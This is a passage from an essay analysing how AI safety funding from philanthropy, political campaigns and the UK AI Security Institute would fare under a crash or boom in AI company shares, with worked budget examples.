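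Suppose a funder has a $10 billion endowment, with $8 billion in AI shares and $2 billion in government bonds, and spends 5% of it, or $500 million, each year. If the shares fall by 80%, the endowment is worth $3.6 billion and the yearly budget drops to $180 million. The deliverable share is then 36% of the original budget. If the funder had already promised $300 million a year to existing grantees, it couldn't keep those promises without spending more than 5% of its endowment.

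The funder could avoid this by changing the rule, because its bonds alone would cover $500 million a year for four years even if the shares became worthless. An endowment mostly in AI shares can therefore protect safety work through a crash if the funder keeps a few years of grants in safer assets and is willing to spend them.

Whether the funder should sell more of its shares depends on when money does the most good. Suppose AI shares have a 10% chance of falling by 80% and a 90% chance of rising by 9%. If the funder swaps $4 billion of shares for bonds, it misses $360 million of gains if the shares rise and avoids $3.2 billion of losses if they crash. Because a rise is nine times as likely, the expected missed gains and avoided losses roughly balance. The swap is then worthwhile only if a dollar does more good after a crash than without one.

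One person who answered Chen doubted this, suggesting that a crash might be fine because funding would be "worth much less in that world". Another thought a crash probably implied that AI systems were much further from rapidly improving themselves. If shares fell because progress had stalled, safety researchers would have more time, and a smaller budget might be enough.

But shares could also fall while the danger stayed the same. Chen gives the example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's system. A price war could have a similar effect by making AI companies much less profitable while their models kept improving. Managers would then be under pressure to cut safety teams, which is the scenario outside funding is meant for. Outside funders would have less money to replace those teams at the same time, a problem banks call wrong-way risk.

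A crash might let each remaining dollar buy more, because laid-off researchers would be easier to hire and computing would be cheaper. If costs fell by a third, the example funder's $180 million would buy what $270 million buys today, which is still only about half of its original budget. The possibility of lower costs after a crash is another reason to keep some money out of AI shares.

Money already paid out is safer still. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* considers the precedent of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 ended a large source of donations. FTX's creditors could try to reclaim past gifts because of the fraud behind them. Without fraud, a charity that has received the proceeds of AI company shares doesn't face this risk if the share price later falls. A funder who expects a crash can therefore pay several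 years of a grant upfront.

### If AI shares keep rising

In a boom, the problem is that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would grow fastest when other donors were also richest. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a set baseline. Canelakes puts the first increase at about $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November. With the extra shares, the fund would then be worth about $148 billion, twice as much as before.

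Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 5% of this went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient is on track to commit in 2026. But Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked on deciding where AI safety money goes. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17–33 million. At the same rate, $3 billion a year would need 90 to 180 grantmakers.

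The number of grants matters more than the total amount of money. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, two smaller funders, set aside about $10 million this autumn for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* gives an expected range of $100,000 to $2 million for most grants. Spending $2 billion would take 4,000 such grants at an average of $500,000, or about 13 grants the size of Resolution's.

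Coefficient Giving now makes larger grants and approves them faster. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Larger, faster grants save staff time, but a mistake about one organisation now has larger consequences. Coefficient still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. It closed an open call for proposals that it would have preferred to keep, so that staff could help new organisations get started.

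The organisations that receive the money also need people. At $500,000 per person per year, including computing, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 people, and spending another $2 billion would require 4,000 more. AI companies would compete for many of the same people and could offer higher pay in a boom. Grantees can ease part of the shortage with AI agents, but they still need experienced people to direct the agents.

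Timing may be an even harder problem. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Suppose an employee donates in May 2027, a funder takes three months to choose a project, and the project takes six months to hire its staff. The work starts in February 2028. If AI research at Anthropic is close to fully automated by the end of 2027, as Todd's extrapolation suggests it could be, this money contributes nothing before then, and its deliverable share is zero even if Anthropic's stock keeps its value.

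Donors who can give now therefore have an advantage that later donors cannot make up for by giving more. Coefficient makes the same argument for growing quickly, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. In a conversation published by Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, Tuna said that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. More donors would make it less dependent on one fortune, but if most of the new ones work at AI companies, a crash in those companies' valuations would shrink their wealth at the same time.

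### Election spending

In 2026, safety groups rapidly increased their spending on campaigns for politicians who would regulate AI. This was a hedge, partly because money alone cannot give outsiders the authority to stop a company. Campaigns can expand faster than new research groups because they can use existing consultants and media companies to turn donations into advertising within weeks.

Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the super PAC planned to spend $125 million to elect allies who wanted lighter regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the situation in mid-October, less than three weeks before the elections.

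| Group | Aim | Sums reported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Lighter regulation | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left |
| Tomorrow Together | AI safety | $4 million in announced spending |
| Public First | AI safety | A further $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener for Congress |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI safety | $1.65 million in new donations, $1.2 million spent |

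The amounts for the safety groups are recent payments, so they understate the year's total. Anthropic has also given Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither donation can be used to influence the election of any candidate, although Bloomberg Government's headline about the first suggested otherwise. The money pays for public education and policy work, but it may free other donors' money for campaigns.

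Leading the Future had spent only 23% of its planned $125 million by then. It received no donations in the third quarter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after the company's staff protested. Donors can therefore withdraw political money even while AI companies are doing well, if their colleagues object.

The size of a campaign budget is also a poor guide to what it achieves. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin attribute the super PAC's troubles above all to voters, who overwhelmingly want regulation. If they are right, the safety groups' money may also have mattered less than it seems, because the public already favored regulation.

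A crash would probably damage this hedge less than it would damage research. Some of the safety money comes from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Leading the Future also depends on AI investors. If both sides lost 80% of their budgets, neither would gain an advantage, whereas an alignment project that lost 80% of its budget would have no opponent's losses to offset its own.

### Publicly funded institutes

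The British government funds the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and researches safeguards, so the institute doesn't have to sell shares to pay its staff. DSIT, the ministry that runs it, plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The £240 million for the last four of those years was already in the spending plans that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

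The plan gives the institute stability that few charities have, but its budget doesn't grow with the problem. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. A leading company's compute will grow 27-fold over the same three years if it keeps tripling every year. Private funders can respond much faster. At roughly $1.35 to the pound, the $352 million that Coefficient committed in August is probably more than the institute's budget for all four years.

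The institute can pass some of its money on to outside researchers, but on a smaller scale. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 grants of that size. Such projects can test new ideas but could not replace a large company's safety team.

Governments can also change what an institute works on. In 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards security. Improve the News' *UK* presents the argument that this was a logical development because security had always been a key part of the institute's work. Even so, an institute's staff can keep their full budget and still be unable to study the failure that the public most needs them to.

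Having both public and private funding is most useful if the two are likely to be cut for different reasons. A fall in AI shares would not change the institute's planned budget, and a minister who narrowed the institute's remit would not affect Coefficient's grants. A general recession could reduce both. Chen reports that some Anthropic employees think a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. If that happened, the government would be looking for savings in the same year that the donors lost their fortunes.
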